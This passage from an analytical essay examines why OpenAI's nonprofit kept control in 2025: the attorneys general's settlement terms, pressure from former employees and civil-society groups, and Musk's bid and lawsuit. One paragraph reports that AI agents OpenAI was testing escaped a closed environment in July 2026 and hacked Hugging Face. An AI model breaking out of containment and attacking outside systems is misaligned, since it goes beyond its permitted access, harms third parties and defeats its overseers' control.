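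Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether the stake was a fair price. Fortune objected that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value for what it gave up. Moelis analysed the transaction for Delaware, but Delaware's announcement does not include the bank's valuation. In agreeing not to object, Bonta relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

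Bonta also gained new ways to supervise the company. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a sale of the PBC, a change in its mission or a reduction in the nonprofit's own rights. He can hire experts to examine such a transaction at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI agreed that a San Francisco court would decide any dispute over the settlement, so Bonta can now enforce that agreement as well as rely on his disputed powers over an out-of-state charity.

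Bloomberg Government's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, dismissed all this as "a hastily arranged deal". The final steps were quick. OpenAI gave California formal notice on 10 and 13 October, and the two sides dated their agreement 27 October. But by then Delaware had been reviewing the restructuring for more than a year.

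The October settlement is only indirect evidence about the May decision. The attorneys general probably had more leverage in October, when SoftBank's deadline was two months away, than in the spring. But they had the same legal powers in May, and OpenAI already knew about the deadline. A company that accepted a ban on weighing profit against safety to avoid a lawsuit could well have kept its nonprofit in control for the same reason.

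### The limits of the settlement

Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December plan, but it called the nonprofit's new powers "a significant downgrade" from managing the business. Outside safety and security, PBC directors can still weigh the mission against profit, for example on lobbying. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. According to 80,000 Hours, Microsoft can now sell products based on AGI under rights that run until 2032, though those rights excluded AGI in the old structure.

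A more basic weakness is that the two boards overlap. At first, every director except Kolter sat on both. The settlement required one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and required directors on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. The PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide that training.

The settlement also requires most PBC directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* argued that four of the eight directors OpenAI treated as independent plausibly were not.

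Shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain warned that investors would use this power against directors who took the mission too seriously. For now, if each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. That protection will shrink if the nonprofit sells shares or new investors dilute its stake.

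The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen thought the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, but Altman's return within days supports Weissman's broader point. On the other side, ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that an expert witness at the 2026 trial said most of the nonprofits he had examined had less control over their for-profit subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit has. This is a fair point about charities in general, but few of them own a business whose product they consider potentially catastrophic.

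### How the settlement has worked since

On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the settlement's deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as its second director without a seat on the PBC's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of OpenAI in October 2026, judged that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards. Christiano's expertise makes him more than a token appointment, but the other nine directors can easily outvote him and Kolter.

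The report card also raised conflicts of interest. It said that about two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal equity. D'Angelo was one of the four members of the Safety and Security Committee when the settlement took effect. Whitmer had warned at the time that these four part-time directors had no permanent staff and would face enormous commercial pressure not to block a product.

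The most serious test of OpenAI's safety practices came in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The committee's power to stop a release was of little use because the models were still experimental. But the committee is also responsible for reviewing safety practices during development, when the failure occurred.

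On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC. He asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office.

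Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI had promised his office "timely information about its operations" in the settlement. If the allegation is true, the regular meetings did not give Bonta the information he needed about the company's most serious known safety failure.

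Bonta did not present the suit as an attempt to enforce the 2025 settlement. The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its opening pages do not mention the settlement. Those laws apply to ordinary companies as well as charities, so Bonta could probably have brought a similar case even if OpenAI had carried out the December plan. The suit is therefore weak evidence about how well the settlement works. But it makes it more plausible that Bonta would have gone to court in 2025 if OpenAI had refused to change its plan.

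## The case for the former employees, civil society and other pressures

Jennings and Bonta had the power to sue OpenAI, but other people were also trying to stop the restructuring. Altman acknowledged some of them in his 5 May letter to employees, quoted by Fortune (2025), when he credited "civic leaders" alongside the two attorneys general. He did not identify them, and in that sentence he mentioned neither the former employees nor Musk.

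| Date | Event | Aimed at | Days before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2024 | Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, files an amicus brief | The judge in Musk's case | 127 |
| 29 January 2025 | A coalition of California nonprofits asks for legal action | Bonta | 96 |
| 14 February | OpenAI's board rejects Musk's takeover bid | Musk | 80 |
| 4 March | The judge refuses to block the restructuring but offers an early trial | Musk and OpenAI | 62 |
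| 9 April | The California coalition files a formal petition | Bonta | 26 |
| 11 April | Twelve former employees submit their brief | The judge in Musk's case | 24 |
| 23 April | Not For Private Gain publishes an open letter | Both attorneys general | 12 |
| 1 May | The judge lets several of Musk's claims proceed | Musk and OpenAI | 4 |

### The former employees' brief

The twelve former employees had an authority on nonprofit control that outside lawyers lacked. Reuters, CNBC and others reported their objection while the board was still considering its plan.

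Five of the twelve then took the objection to the officials who could act on it by signing the open letter of 23 April, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. They were Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry. Lessig, who had filed the brief for them, signed too. Another five former employees signed the letter but not the brief, bringing the number of former employees who signed at least one of the two documents to 17.

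The group also sent the letter to OpenAI's nonprofit board, so the directors had the former employees' main argument less than two weeks before they announced their decision. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the nonprofit "will be strengthened". This went a little further than the earlier statement that the nonprofit wasn't going anywhere, but again did not promise that it would keep control. The spokesperson also repeated the remark about former employees working at Anthropic. The group replied that none of the letter's signatories from OpenAI worked there.

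OpenAI was thus still defending the December plan twelve days before dropping it. The April criticism may therefore have influenced the decision, although companies often defend a plan in public while reconsidering it in private.

The timing of the official reviews suggests that the brief did not play a large role. Jennings had opened hers six months earlier, and Delaware News (2025) lists keeping the nonprofit in control among her aims from the start. She gave that account in October 2025, after she had secured nonprofit control, so she may have made her early aims sound more settled than they were. But she hardly needed former employees to alert her to the issue, since OpenAI had published the December plan.

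The judge's refusal to accept the brief matters less to this question. It kept the former employees' evidence out of her ruling, but journalists had already reported that evidence, and the attorneys general could read it in the court file.

Ten days after the decision, OpenAI's lawyers cited the brief to defend the 2019 structure. They quoted from four different pages, so they had evidently read it with some care, but that does not show whether any director had read it before 5 May or found it persuasive. Neither attorney general appears to have cited the brief publicly. In the California Department of Justice's October statement, Bonta credited his office's "extensive negotiations with OpenAI".

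The commitment on the Charter is the one part of the settlement that may reflect the brief. Not For Private Gain recounted that a Delaware official called it a key concession. The former employees had relied on the Charter, but so had the open letter, which directly asked both attorneys general to preserve the Charter's promise to assist a safer rival. The Charter is also OpenAI's best-known statement of its principles, and lawyers reviewing a change to the company would have read it anyway.

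### The open letter and Encode's brief

More than 30 people signed the open letter Not For Private Gain (2025), among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several professors of corporate law. The letter gave the attorneys general a legal argument for insisting that the nonprofit keep control, however much OpenAI offered to pay for it.

The argument relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision under which the people who control a charity created for a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. If they approve something that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to it, they exceed the charity's legal powers, even if they gain nothing personally. The signatories argued that control over a leading AI company served OpenAI's purpose better than any sum of money could, and that health and education grants would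 not serve it at all. They compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

OpenAI's main defence was that it had to raise money to stay competitive. The signatories answered that staying competitive helps the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead, and that the main reason to believe this was OpenAI's duty, as a nonprofit, to put humanity first. They had a point, though a charity that controls an underfunded company may not have much influence over AGI either. They also argued that OpenAI had not shown why simpler shares required the nonprofit to give up control. The May plan supported this argument by simplifying the shares while keeping the nonprofit in control.

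The signatories asked for much more than OpenAI conceded in May, which was only a weaker form of nonprofit control. They wanted the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, ask the company a series of questions and preserve all six safeguards in the capped-profit structure. They also asked for the nonprofit's board to have its own staff and budget, and for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure.

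The letter came too late to start the officials' talks with OpenAI, but it could have made them firmer in the last days. It told Jennings and Bonta that a larger stake for the nonprofit would not fix the problem, and that respected legal scholars would say so publicly if the officials accepted one.

Two of the signatories, Sunny Gandhi and Nathan Calvin, worked for Encode, which had objected much earlier. Encode (2024) filed a brief in Musk's case two days after OpenAI published the December plan, and argued that the restructuring would undermine the company's commitment to public safety. Hinton supported the brief. According to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the court accepted briefs from Encode and Delaware's attorney general.

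Timing probably explains the difference in treatment. Encode wrote when Musk was asking for an injunction to halt the restructuring until trial, and a judge deciding on an injunction weighs the public interest. The former employees wrote when the question was whether Musk's complaint stated valid legal claims. Encode had also made the case for nonprofit control to the court more than three months before the former employees, who added evidence from inside the company.

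### The California coalition

The San Francisco Foundation, a large community foundation, and LatinoProsperity, a nonprofit that works to close the Latino wealth gap, led the California coalition. Twenty-seven leaders of foundations and nonprofits signed its first letter to Bonta, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025). They wanted him to investigate, and to block any conversion unless OpenAI valued its charitable assets properly and reserved them for the public.

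They had a local precedent. In the 1990s Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary. Under pressure from regulators, it agreed to fund two independent foundations with more than $3 billion in cash and stock. One of them, The California Endowment, was now in the coalition.

By 9 April the coalition had about 60 members, including branches of the Teamsters and other unions. It filed a formal petition that day. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported that the petition would require Bonta, who was already investigating, to respond.

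The petitioners complained that the nonprofit would lose control, but they cared most about its money and independence. Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, said that day that the coalition was "not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit" (San Francisco Foundation, *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, 2025). When OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, he objected that the announcement did not address the nonprofit's "independence from profit-seeking" (San Francisco Foundation, *News Round-Up*). He wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to a separate public trust.

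So the coalition did not get what it most wanted, and OpenAI's concession was closer to the demands of the former employees and Not For Private Gain. OpenAI was therefore probably not trying to satisfy the coalition. The coalition's pressure may still have contributed to the decision, because a company under pressure from several groups may choose the concession that harms it least.

In a press release published by the Economic Security Project, one of its members, the coalition, which later campaigned as EyesOnOpenAI, called itself "one of the driving forces" that pushed Bonta to investigate and so led to OpenAI's decision. The dates do not support the claim that it prompted the investigation, which Bonta says began in about the spring of 2024, long before the coalition's first letter.

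A more modest version of the argument is plausible, in which the petitioners influenced OpenAI without persuading it, by making it harder for Bonta to approve the plan. He is an elected Democrat, and the petitioners included unions and some of California's largest foundations, so he would have had to explain himself to them if he had let the plan through. For this to work, OpenAI's directors only had to believe that he might sue. The company clearly thought the petition could affect him, because its lawyers sent him a rebuttal even after it had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

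### Who the "civic leaders" were

OpenAI's lawyers used the phrase "civic leaders" loosely in that rebuttal. They credited the board's decision partly to "consultation with civic leaders", but they also called the petitioners "civic and nonprofit leaders" and wrote that OpenAI had created a commission to learn from civic leaders "who share its vision". The phrase could therefore cover OpenAI's own advisers, its critics, or both, and it let the company thank the public without conceding that any particular critic had been right.

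The commission is the only group of advisers that OpenAI identified. On 15 April OpenAI (2025) appointed four people to it: the labour leader Dolores Huerta, the former newspaper publisher Monica Lozano, the former foundation president Robert Ross, and the attorney Jack Oliver. Click2Houston's *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers* (2025) noted that Oliver was also a longtime Republican fundraiser. Daniel Zingale, who had advised California governors of both parties, convened the group.

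OpenAI had recruited Ross and Zingale from the same small philanthropic community in California that was petitioning against it. Both had been senior figures at The California Endowment, whose current president had signed the coalition's January letter. The commission also invited all the petitioners to give their views.

But OpenAI had asked the commission for advice on its philanthropy, not on who should control the business. Fortune (2025) reported on 17 April that the company set up the commission partly to signal that the nonprofit would survive the conversion. The advisers had 90 days to report their findings to the board, which made its decision after 20 days.

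The commission's report, released on 17 July, recommended that a nonprofit continue to control OpenAI, because the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation to govern alone, Newsday reported. The recommendations were not binding, and the board had already announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In its response, OpenAI (2025) again described the commission's purpose as advising on philanthropy.

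Huerta or Ross, who had better access to the board than any petitioner, may have told directors the same thing privately in April, but no public record shows that they did. The commission is better evidence that OpenAI was worried about its standing in California, and that worry would also have made it more willing to compromise with the state's attorney general.

### Musk's bid and the idea of special votes

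Musk could threaten the plan more directly than any of the civil society groups could, by trying to buy the nonprofit's assets. The board unanimously rejected the offer from his group of investors (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*). Taylor told the jury in 2026 that the offer had surprised him. He said for-profit investors were trying to acquire the nonprofit, which "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*).

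The board could refuse this bid because the nonprofit still controlled the business. The December plan would have made a later bid harder to resist. Once the business was a PBC with ordinary shares, a hostile bidder could have tried to buy enough of them to elect its directors, and a nonprofit with a minority of the votes might have been unable to stop it.

Four days after the board rejected the bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for its nonprofit board to guard against hostile takeovers. Altman and board members were discussing the idea but had made no firm decision, according to Reuters' *OpenAI weighs special voting rights to guard against hostile takeovers, FT reports* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, pointed out that such rights would also help the company answer criticism that it had moved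 away from its mission.

This report came more than seven weeks before the former employees' brief. If it was accurate, OpenAI's leaders were already considering leaving the nonprofit with real power, for a reason of their own. The structure OpenAI completed in October resembles the February idea quite closely, because the nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors through a special class of stock. But the resemblance is only limited evidence that the February idea led to this structure, since special shares are a standard way to separate control from ownership and the attorneys general might have insisted on them anyway.

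The takeover threat also doesn't explain the timing. By mid-February OpenAI had the idea of keeping the nonprofit in control, but in late April its spokesperson was still defending the restructuring without promising to do so. Musk's bid probably made the option more attractive to the board, but something else, most likely the negotiations with the two states, turned it into a commitment.

### Musk's lawsuit

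On 4 March Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an injunction. She wrote that he had not shown he was likely to win, and that his attempt to buy OpenAI undermined his claim that the restructuring would harm him irreparably (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*). The central dispute was whether his early donations had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money only for the agreed purpose. She called this a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

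OpenAI welcomed the ruling, but parts of it were bad news for the company. The judge agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm", as quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025). She also offered to hold a trial on the core claim in the autumn of 2025, just before SoftBank's deadline, but the trial did not begin until the spring of 2026.

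In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, Lovely read the order as a signal that the claim might succeed if someone with a clear right to sue brought it. The attorneys general had that right. If OpenAI's lawyers read the order the same way, Musk's defeat made the officials' unspoken threat more serious, because a federal judge had indicated that the claim had substance.

Musk asked Bonta to make him a relator, a private person who sues on the state's behalf, but Bonta's office refused in April. OpenAI's lawyers mentioned the refusal in their letter of 15 May.

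The ruling of 1 May was the last of these pressures before the announcement. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed several of Musk's claims, including those for breach of an express contract and false advertising. She let others proceed, including fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of an implied contract (one that a court infers from people's conduct). The charitable trust claim had already survived in March.

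She issued that order on a Thursday, and OpenAI announced its decision the following Monday. The board was in talks with two states and is unlikely to have reversed its plan over a weekend because of one ruling. At most, the order confirmed a risk the directors had known about since March.

### The 2026 verdict

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI's turn to for-profit business had breached the trust created by Musk's donations of $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Musk wanted Altman removed from his post and about $150 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had sued after the two- or three-year time limits on his claims had expired. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI within two hours and that Musk said he would appeal.

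Keeping nonprofit control helped OpenAI in that courtroom. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the nonprofit had roughly $200 billion in assets and was overseen by "not 1 but 2 state attorneys general". That argument would have been harder to make if the company had carried out the December plan.

The verdict does not show why the board changed its mind in 2025. The jury had to decide whether Musk could recover for promises he said OpenAI's founders had made to him years earlier, and a defence based on the filing deadline depends on when he should have sued. Neither issue required jurors to examine why the board kept the nonprofit in control. The directors also could not have known in May 2025 that OpenAI would win, and they had to plan around a case whose central question the judge had recently called a toss-up.
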